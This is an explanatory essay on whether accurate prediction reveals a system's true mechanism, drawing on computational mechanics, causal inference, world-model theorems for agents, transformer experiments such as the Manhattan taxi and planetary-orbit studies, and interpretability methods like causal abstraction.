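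Shalizi and Crutchfield also list their assumptions. The forecaster knows the exact probability of every sequence, the symbols and time steps are discrete, the rules never change, and the forecaster uses only the series' own past. Dredging a harbour would violate the assumption that the rules never change.

Real forecasters also have to estimate the probabilities. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* starts with one state and adds another whenever a statistical test shows that pasts in the same state lead to different next symbols. If the process has finitely many causal states and a short enough past can identify each one, the chance of finding the wrong states falls to zero as the data grow. However, the number of possible pasts doubles with each extra binary symbol. For a source as random as a fair coin,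 a million symbols are enough to estimate probabilities only for sequences of up to about 20 symbols.

### From the next symbol to the whole future

The causal states are the smallest perfect predictor only when the goal is to predict futures of every length. A smaller summary can be enough for shorter forecasts.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice and writes each result as 0 or 1, then writes 0 if the two results were the same and 1 if they were different, and repeats this cycle forever. After the first toss of a cycle, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever way the coin fell. A forecaster who cares only about the next symbol can therefore put both cases in one group, and needs only three groups in total: "either symbol", "certainly 0" and "certainly 1". These groups store about 1.25 bits. But the first toss affects the symbol after next, so the process has five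 causal states, which store about 2.25 bits.

It may seem to follow that a forecaster could be perfect at next-symbol prediction and poor at longer forecasts. That is impossible if the forecaster has to keep predicting after every new symbol. The probability of any future is a product of next-symbol probabilities:

P(x₁x₂x₃ | past) = P(x₁ | past) × P(x₂ | past, x₁) × P(x₃ | past, x₁, x₂)

The probability of a sequence of future symbols is the product of each symbol's probability given everything before it. A model that gives the right probability for the next symbol after every possible past therefore also gives the right probabilities for futures of any length.

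Shalizi and Shalizi show that a summary sufficient for the best next-symbol forecast is also sufficient for forecasting the whole future, provided the forecaster can always update it from the old summary and the new symbol. The three groups in the coin example can't always be updated this way, because a forecaster who has forgotten the first toss can't tell, after seeing the second, whether "certainly 0" or "certainly 1" comes next. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) extends the result to continuous-valued measurements.

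If a system trained only to predict the next symbol ever does so perfectly, it must keep enough information to identify the causal state. This is one reason researchers have looked for such information inside language models. The theorem guarantees much less about systems that predict well but imperfectly. An average error of a thousandth of a bit per symbol adds up to one bit over 1,000 symbols. If a particular past occurs only once in a million steps, a system can be completely wrong about what follows it with almost no effect on its average score.

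### A source with a larger best predictor

Even a perfect predictor need not resemble the process that produces the symbols. Crutchfield's own example in *The Calculi of Emergence* is a source with two hidden states, A and B:

- From A, the source always emits 1. It then stays in A or moves to B, with equal chance.
- From B, the source emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and moves to A, with equal chance.

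An observer sees only the 0s and 1s. After a 0, the source must be in A. After that, each 1 leaves the observer less sure. The source may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps since the 0. Each of these n + 1 histories has the same probability, (1/2)ⁿ, and in n of them the source is now in B. So the chance that it is in B is n/(n + 1), and since B emits a 0 half the time,

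P(next symbol is 0 after n ones) = n / (2(n + 1))

The table below gives the first few values and how often each situation occurs.

| Ones since the last 0 | Chance that the source is in B | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Share of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/64 |

The chance of a 0 keeps rising toward one-half but never reaches it. Every n gives a different forecast, so every n is a separate causal state, and the ε-machine has infinitely many. Crutchfield and Shalizi calculate in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* that they store about 2.71 bits. The source itself has two equally common states and stores 1 bit, a figure that *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) warns would understate the complexity of its output. (Crutchfield counted the hidden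 process as having a complexity of zero, because the sequence of As and Bs would look like coin tosses to anyone who could see it.)

The source is in one of two states, A or B. The best predictor is larger because the observer has to keep track of how likely each state is, and those odds can take infinitely many values.

The smallest perfect predictor is therefore not always the mechanism, or even close to it in size. Improving a forecaster would not gradually turn it into the two-state source either. A forecaster who counted runs of 1s up to three, then up to ten, then up to fifty would predict better at each step, but each step would add more states, none of which would be A or B. The improvements would also soon become too small to notice, because only about 6 symbols in 1,000 follow a run of ten or more 1s, and the true chance of a 0 after any such run is between 45% and 50%.

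Crutchfield's partial answer to this problem is to move to a more powerful kind of model when the number of states keeps growing. Here, a single state with a counter is enough. The counter goes up by one after each 1 and resets after each 0, and a short formula turns its value into the forecast. This model describes the output compactly and exactly, but the real source contains no counter.

A researcher could also look for hidden states directly, by searching for the smallest source that would produce the observed probabilities. This might find A and B, but it could not show that the real source has them. Crutchfield and Shalizi draw a source with three hidden states that produces exactly the same output. It stores 1.5 bits, but two of its states have identical futures, so it predicts no better than the two-state version. Both sources fit the data equally well, so someone who preferred the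 smaller one would be relying on simplicity.

The real mechanism in Crutchfield's example is the logistic map, x_next = rx(1 − x) with r = 4, not the two-state source. He produced the 0s and 1s by recording a 0 whenever x was above about 0.854 and a 1 otherwise. State A corresponds to x below one-half and state B to x above it. With a threshold of one-half, the record would have been indistinguishable from a fair coin, with one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero. The same equation therefore appears to store either nothing or 2.71 bits, depending on where the observer sets the threshold.

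The source isn't a rare exception. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) explains that infinitely many causal states are the normal result when the current hidden state and a symbol do not together determine the next hidden state. It studies a source with three hidden states and uncountably many causal states. In such cases the statistical complexity is usually infinite, according to *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022).

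There is also a condition under which the predictor does match the source. Travers and Crutchfield prove that the ε-machine has the same states and transitions as the source if:

- the source has finitely many states and can get from any one to any other;
- each state and the symbol it emits together determine the next state;
- no two states give the same probabilities for all futures.

The Even Process meets all three conditions. The two-state source fails the second, because a 1 emitted from A can lead to either A or B. So prediction fixes a source's structure if we already know that the source is of the right kind. We can't establish that from the output alone, though we can sometimes rule it out. For example, the forecasts for Crutchfield's source never stop changing, so no finite source meeting the three conditions could have produced its output.

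Readers can also take the name "causal states" to mean more than the theorems prove. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only in an "extremely weak sense", in which one kind of event regularly follows another. Shalizi and Shalizi think it is unclear whether the states are causal in any stronger sense, but keep the name because the alternatives are more awkward. Predicting the effects of an intervention requires information that a record of undisturbed behaviour may not contain.

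### Causal direction

Suppose that researchers measure how much people exercise, X, and how good their mood is, Y. They express both as standard deviations above or below the average. In one model, exercise affects mood:

X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1
Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 0.36

The variance of Y is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.8. In the reversed model, mood affects exercise:

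Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1
X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 0.36

Both models imply the same probability for every pair of values. If the researchers learn that a person has a mood of 2, both models give the same best guess for that person's exercise, 1.6. No amount of such data would favour one model over the other.

The models predict different results if a drug set everybody's mood to 2. If exercise affects mood, the drug has no effect on exercise, and mean exercise stays at 0. If mood affects exercise, mean exercise rises to 1.6.

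In a third model that fits equally well, good health causes both, and X and Y each equal about 0.894 times health plus separate noise of variance 0.2. The correlation is again 0.8, but changing people's mood would not affect how much they exercise.

| Model | Mean exercise among people with a mood of 2 | Mean exercise if a drug sets mood to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise affects mood | 1.6 | 0 |
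| Mood affects exercise | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Health affects both | 1.6 | 0 |

The drug trial would distinguish the second model from the other two. Researchers could distinguish those two by making people exercise more and seeing whether their mood improved.

A model with the wrong causal direction is exactly as likely as the right one to pass any test of prediction on undisturbed data. By Bayes' rule, passing such a test therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, however accurate the predictions are. Correlation is thus no evidence for any one of these three models over the others, which is a stronger claim than the usual warning that correlation is weak evidence of causation.

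The example depends on normal distributions and linear relationships. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that researchers can recover the direction of causation from undisturbed data if the relationship is linear, the noise is not normal, and no hidden variable affects both quantities. Suppose X and the noise are each spread evenly over a limited range. The highest values of Y then occur only when X is also near its maximum, so X varies much less there than at middling values of Y. A reversed model with the same amount of noise everywhere can't reproduce this. But researchers may not be able to tell from the data whether a hidden variable affects both quantities.

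Knowing which change came first can help too, though the barometer, which falls before the rain, shows that it isn't decisive.

### Success across many shifts

Predictions about interventions could settle whether exercise affects mood or the reverse. Mathematicians can ask how many such predictions a system must get right before it must also have the whole causal structure right. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) answer a version of this question for agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

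Richens and Everitt consider an agent making a decision whose outcome depends on several variables in its environment. Someone may then change the environment by intervening on individual variables or by choosing at random between such interventions. The agent learns what changed and chooses again. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best choice after every such change, its choices determine the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect the outcome. If its choices are only close to the best, they determine an approximate structure. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained or how it works internally.

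The exercise example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the agent has to guess a person's exercise as closely as possible, and it knows a drug has set the person's mood to 2. It should guess 0 if exercise affects mood and 1.6 if mood affects exercise. The wrong guess raises its average squared error by 2.56. An agent that always guesses as well as possible must therefore guess differently in the two cases, so anyone who sees its guess can tell which of these two models is correct.

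Even an agent that only chooses between two options can reveal exact probabilities. Suppose that it bets on whether a lamp will be red or blue, and that red normally has probability p. An operator forces the lamp to be red with probability q, and otherwise leaves it alone. The chance of red is then

q + (1 − q)p

The operator tells the agent the value of q and raises it step by step. The agent should switch its bet from blue to red when the chance of red passes one-half. If it switches at q = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p = 0.375. An outsider could then fix some other variable and repeat the procedure. If the switching point moves, that variable affects the lamp.

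The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine the outcome, apart from its direct effect on success. The basic result therefore suits a forecaster or a doctor making a diagnosis better than a robot. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment works, because an agent that could do equally well by always making the same choice would not need to know anything about the environment. The result covers almost all environments, but not special cases in which two effects cancel exactly.

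Under those conditions, this is the strongest link between success and structure in this area. Two models that predict equally well on undisturbed data may imply different best decisions after a shift. A model with the wrong causal structure cannot succeed under every shift, even if it always succeeds on undisturbed data.

It is hard to show that an agent has succeeded to this extent. The theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions after a vast range of interventions, and a tester who had carried them all out could have learned the causal structure directly from the results. A real tester tries a few dozen shifts and extrapolates to the rest, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. If nobody has ever intervened on mood, an agent whose causal model reverses the arrow between exercise and mood could still pass every test.

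The proof shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that an outsider could work out the model from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent contains parts that correspond to the variables. In principle, an enormous table that listed the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem. A table for a realistic environment would need far too many entries to exist, so a compact agent probably does use something more like a model, but this argument relies on limited memory and doesn't follow from the proof.

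### Success at many goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models*, where the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and its actions change the state with fixed probabilities. If the agent reaches each of many goals, including ones that take a long series of steps, nearly as often as the best possible agent would, an outsider can use its choices to estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to any other state.

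Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability p. The outsider can estimate p without pressing the button or looking inside the agent, by offering the agent a choice of two goals for the next 100 presses: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. The agent has to commit to one goal with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice changes when k is about 100p. If it changes at k = 70, then p is about 0.7.

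Longer goals give more precise estimates. The guaranteed error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it requires goals about four times as long. With a single press, the agent's choice would show only whether p is above or below one-half.

The last point is the basis of the paper's second theorem, which is that an agent that cares only about the immediate result can always choose the best action without knowing the probabilities. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, the agent can always pick the first without knowing whether its success rate is 90% or 70%.

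Success at one goal is, for a similar reason, weak evidence that an agent knows how its environment works. In an environment with 10 states and 4 possible actions, a fixed plan that names one action for each state contains at most 20 bits, while the environment has 360 independent probabilities. Many environments must therefore have the same best plan, and an agent that has found it could be wrong about most of how its environment works.

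Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with one that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain rationality conditions acts as if they had a set of beliefs and were trying to get the best expected outcome, but those beliefs could be entirely false. The newer theorem also requires the agent to succeed, so the probabilities that an outsider recovers are close to the true ones.

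However, an agent can know what each action leads to without knowing the mechanism. A driver who can take a car anywhere must know, in effect, that pressing the brake pedal slows it down, but doesn't need to know whether the pedal works through a cable or through fluid in a pipe. That matters only when something changes inside the car, such as a leak in the pipe. An agent that coped with every such fault would fall under the earlier theorem and would need to know much more. Richens and colleagues take the two results as a hint that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

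The requirement of near-perfect success at every goal is also severe. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that does superbly at thousands of ordinary tasks but fails at strange ones, like making a lamp light exactly 70 times. This limits what anyone can conclude about existing AI systems from the theorem alone, although the procedure with the button and the lamp could still test what a particular system has learned.

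Later work has begun to relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents whose choices are partly random and to settings where the agent can't see everything that matters. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for similar theorems about agents that must make robust decisions under uncertainty.

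When part of the environment is hidden, though, no theorem of this kind can recover all of its structure. Crutchfield's source gives the same output with two hidden states as with three. An agent that saw only the 0s and 1s would do equally well at every prediction task in either case, so its success could never show which version was real, and someone would have to open the device to find out.

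## Experiments on neural networks trained where the rules are known

Researchers write the rules of a small artificial world, generate data from it, and train a neural network on the data alone. Because they know the rules, they can test whether a network that predicts new data well has also learned them.

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. Most of these experiments use a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. While computing these probabilities, its internal units take on values called activations, and an experimenter can record or overwrite any of them.

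The question of what mechanism such a network uses to make its predictions is easy to confuse with the question of whether that mechanism matches the one that produced the data. An engineer can know exactly how a pocket calculator works out the speed of a falling ball, even though the process inside the calculator is nothing like a fall. Researchers could likewise understand a network completely and find that it works nothing like its target system.

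### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi trips in Manhattan. The target system was the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of sequences used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after the researchers varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks through the streets.

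The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. A probe, a simple formula that estimates some fact from a network's activations, identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

Predicting legal moves can be very easy, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

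The researchers therefore devised two stricter tests. In the first, the network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. In the second, when two routes lead to different situations, the network should distinguish the continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. These tests resemble the definition of causal states, which also groups pasts by what can follow them. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one.

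| Training routes | Same situation treated alike | Differences between situations found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. If a route has about 40 turns, only a third of routes would include any detour, so a single detour must often have been enough to make a route invalid.

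The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain these flaws.

These results show that a network can plan routes very well without having the map. But the test of whether a network treats the same situation alike is very strict, because a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after one route and not after the other. The random-walk network failed this test half the time and still handled detours almost perfectly, so the detour test is more informative about whether a network will work after a road closure.

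The training data probably explain most of the difference between the networks. A driver who always takes the shortest route never makes a wrong turn, so the data contain no examples of recovering from one. Random walks include every kind of turn. This fits the theorems in which success across more kinds of change reveals more structure.

The 2024 experiments also included language models, which had to work out who sat where from a series of clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer, but scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so the score is now of historical interest.

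### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The next experiment was based on the example of Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton, who explained the orbits with a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999).

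To test for Newton's law, the researchers trained the network further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet, and then had it predict the rest. A scientist who already used forces to predict orbits would need very few examples. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers next gave it force data from thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law says that

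F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the program found instead

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

and for each of four other samples it found a different formula, equally meaningless. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

In the simulation, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the size of the force from positions alone. A test that supplied only positions could therefore seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two force measurements from every test system, which in principle were enough to determine the missing constant.

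A more serious limitation is that the simulated planets did not pull on one another. Each one followed a perfect ellipse, so a network that only continued ellipses would have predicted every orbit in the data correctly. The training data therefore did not favor Newton's account over Kepler's. In the real solar system the two accounts make different predictions, and that difference allowed Le Verrier to find Neptune.

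The same study found a similar pattern in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's. After training on 20 million games, networks of five types chose legal moves about 90% of the time. The researchers then taught them arbitrary labels for a few board positions and tested whether they gave the same label when different moves had led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than a transformer that had never trained on Othello. When another network had to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The network apparently kept little more information about the board than it needed to choose a move.

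#### What followed in 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the planetary network had failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network, they could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

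Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors. These networks predicted better than those that used bins, but they represented the force precisely only when Liu and colleagues also restricted how many past positions each network could use.

| Past positions available | Force recovered by a probe (R²) | Shape of the ellipse recovered by a probe (R²) | Error in long predictions |
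| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | smaller |

Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt, it gives approximately

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² × (acceleration)

The acceleration depends on the current distance from the Sun. A network given two positions can't fit an ellipse unless it also uses some equivalent of this law, but with 100 positions it can work out the ellipse and continue it without the law.

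The formula also suggests why the network with more data predicts better. Suppose each recorded position has a random error of typical size σ. If we ignore the last term, these errors combine to produce an error of √5 × σ, or about 2.2σ, in the next position. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 points can average out most of the errors.

This result shows that the failure in 2025 was not a general limit of transformers. It is also a clear counterexample to the idea Breiman defended, that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the process behind the data, because the network with the better forecasts had the less precise representation of the force.

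However, Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone studying an unknown system would not know what restriction to impose, and forecast accuracy would mislead them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they also had to know which quantities to probe for.

They speculate that the Newtonian network should do better in situations unlike its training data. This could be tested by giving a simulated planet a sudden push. After two new positions, the network that uses forces would have everything it needs to predict the new orbit. The network that fits ellipses would still have up to 98 positions from the old orbit, and its predictions would probably be wrong for some time.

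### Hidden states inside a network

Other researchers have used the mathematics of prediction to work out in advance what a network should contain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on the output of a source with three hidden states. The source moves between the states at random and emits A, B or C at each step, and a different letter is most likely in each state.

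An observer who knows these rules can't see the current state, but can calculate how likely each state is. One version of the source stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits that state's favoured letter 60% of the time. Before seeing any letters, the observer should consider all three states equally likely. After one A the probabilities become 60%, 20% and 20%, and after a second A they become about 73%, 13% and 13%. Each set of three probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle. When Shai and colleagues plotted these points for all possible sequences, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

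They then looked for this pattern in the network's 64 main activations, and the best-fitting flat slice through them showed the same fractal. They fitted the slice using only 20% of the sequences, and it also worked for the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they randomly reassigned the sequences to different points, so the fitting method alone had not created it. The pattern became clearer as training went on and predictions improved.

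They also tested a network on the source that compares two coin tosses, where pasts with the same odds for the next symbol can have different odds for later ones. The network distinguished such pasts. Distances between its activations matched distances between the full sets of probabilities with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the next-symbol odds alone. So a network trained only to predict the next symbol kept the extra information that the theorems require of a perfect predictor.

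These sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols. A probe also shows only that information is present in a network, not how the network produces it or whether that information is used. The taxi networks passed a probe for location, but most of them could not handle detours.

#### How the network calculates the probabilities

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer computes these probabilities. The textbook method updates them one symbol at a time, starting from the previous result. A transformer can't easily do this because its attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, handles all of them at once.

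Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention instead adds up a separate correction for each past symbol:

probabilities now ≈ starting probabilities + (correction for each past symbol)

The corrections shrink with distance into the past, by a factor of 0.55 per step for the source just described. One A raises the probability of the favoured state from 33% to 60%, a correction of 27 points. An A one step earlier adds about 15 more, bringing the total to 75%, close to the correct 73%. After a long run of As, however, the sum approaches 93%, while the correct probability is 82%. The activations just after attention do form a different fractal from the ideal one, and the next layer of the network brings it very close to the ideal.

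This is a good account of the network's mechanism because Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention pattern from theory and then found it in the trained network. The mechanism differs from both the textbook calculation and the source itself, which jumps among three states and never calculates a probability.

#### What the pattern shows about the source

The pattern inside the network is also weaker evidence about the source than it may seem, because different sources can produce the same output, as Crutchfield's two-state and three-state sources do.

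In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences made up of four symbols that a single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, could generate. No ordinary source with a finite number of hidden states could produce exactly the same sequences. The networks' activations matched the possible states of the qubit much better than they matched a conventional approximation. They also used a process that even a finite quantum system can't generate, and again found the pattern of the smallest mathematical model.

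An ordinary computer can calculate a qubit's behaviour and print the same symbols, so the activations don't show that a qubit produced the data. Riechers and colleagues say that the pattern depends only on the process, not on whatever generates it. They found almost the same pattern in transformers and in several older types of network. This agreement is good evidence that the pattern reflects the data rather than the design of a particular network, but it shouldn't be counted as several independent pieces of evidence for a particular mechanism.

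#### Finding separate parts

A mechanism usually has several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network can find them. They ran five small sources side by side and combined each set of five outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the tokens to show that there were five sources.

A network could track every combination of hidden states together, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each source separately, which would take 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the information about each source lay in its own, nearly independent set of directions. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

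This is some of the best evidence that training for prediction can reveal real organisation in the target system. But Shai and colleagues also found that networks tend to represent sources as separate parts even when this loses information. In another experiment, they randomly replaced some of the tokens. An observer can't tell which tokens were replaced, so the probabilities for the five sources become linked and can't be tracked separately without loss. The networks still went through an early stage with about 10 dimensions. They later expanded when the noise was strong, but stayed close to this simpler form when it was weak. Separate parts in a network are therefore weaker evidence of separate parts in the world than they would be if networks had no such tendency.

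It is not yet clear how much of this applies to large language models, whose training text has no known hidden states to compare with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar patterns in these models. The method breaks activations into many simpler features, then looks for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can be misleading, because unrelated features may happen to cover different parts of it. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect.

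### Same answers, different internals

Networks can learn the same task accurately but work in different ways, so accuracy alone does not show how a network works. An early test of this used addition on a clock face with 59 hours. On an ordinary clock, 10 + 3 = 1, and the networks had to learn the same kind of sum for numbers from 0 to 58. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that differed mainly in whether attention could vary with the input. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but they added them differently.

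The network with ordinary attention used a method called the Clock, which other researchers had already found. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles by means of a trigonometric identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

This requires the network to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The other network had fixed attention and used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The direction of that midpoint from the centre, up to a half-turn, gives the sum, much as an angle picks out a slice of pizza.

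The Pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. The network got 33% of the sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91% with three.

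This weakness allowed the researchers to distinguish between the methods, which they could not have done from right answers alone. If a network uses the Pizza method, its score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

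*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later disputed how deep the difference is, arguing that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, one group of units may respond to roughly every fourth number and another to numbers with a different spacing, and together the groups identify the answer.

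The two accounts can both be right. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, but the more general account explains why both work. The obvious way to make the training data is to add the numbers and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more. Under either account, the networks reach the same answers differently, even though the rule fits on one line.

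Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, present a case where the difference is easier to see. They used networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a point as input and giving its colour as output, so a complete picture shows everything the network can do. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the ones that drew them. The researchers then used standard training to make another network draw the same skull.

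The two networks' pictures matched, but their internal activations were very different. The evolved network built the skull from a few reusable patterns. The trained one had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured and entangled representation, in which the network handles one feature in several disconnected places and the same units affect unrelated features. Varying individual weights was much more likely to alter the skull coherently in the evolved network than in the trained one.

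The experiment is unusual because the evolved network generated the training data, so its parts were the true mechanism. The trained network reproduced the evolved network's output across the whole picture without having the same parts. The picture covered every possible input, so a critic could not argue, as with the taxi and planet experiments, that more varied data would have forced the network to learn the rules.

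The example is tiny, though, and the researchers present it as a reason for concern, not as proof that large networks have the same problem. The 2026 experiment with five sources partly addresses that concern, since standard training produced well-separated parts there. But the tasks differ in a way that may matter, because the five sources varied independently and so the data contained evidence that they were separate, while a single picture of a skull contains no evidence that the jaw could move without the eyes.

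### Whether inspection gives a unique answer

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks, can still face underdetermination. Researchers can look inside a network instead of inferring its mechanism from its results, but they still have to infer an algorithm from thousands of numbers, and several algorithms may fit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. The networks calculated simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. They found that several subsets of a network's units could reproduce its behaviour, and that one subset could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could match the network's causal structure, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of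 the same network.

The same electronic unit can be interpreted as calculating two different logical functions, and nothing about the unit itself determines which interpretation is correct. Suppose its output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means "true", the unit calculates "and". If low means "true", it calculates "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

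This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, since both readings predict the same result for any change to the unit. Ambiguity is more serious when two explanations attribute the behavior to different parts, because they then predict different effects from changing one of those parts.

#### Causal abstraction

That is the basis of causal abstraction, the most developed reply to the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat a proposed explanation as a simple causal model and the network as a detailed one. The explanation has to say which units correspond to each of its variables. It is correct if changing the units and then translating the result into the explanation's terms always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the explanation itself:

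translate(result of changing the network) = result of the corresponding change in the explanation

In one of their examples, a small network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two inputs match.
2. Check whether the last two inputs match.
3. Output 1 if both checks gave the same result, and 0 otherwise.

Two units in the network calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the first two inputs match, and one is positive when they differ, so in the explanation this pair of units corresponds to step 1.

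To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. The experimenter then replaces the values of the two units with their values from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the explanation is right, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and output 1. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they can repeat it for every combination of inputs.

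Such tests can reject explanations that fit all the outputs. Suppose someone claims the network checks the first pair but works out its answer separately from all four inputs. A network that worked this way would give the same outputs, but the check on the first pair would have no effect on the answer. Changing the two units does affect the answer, so the claim is wrong.

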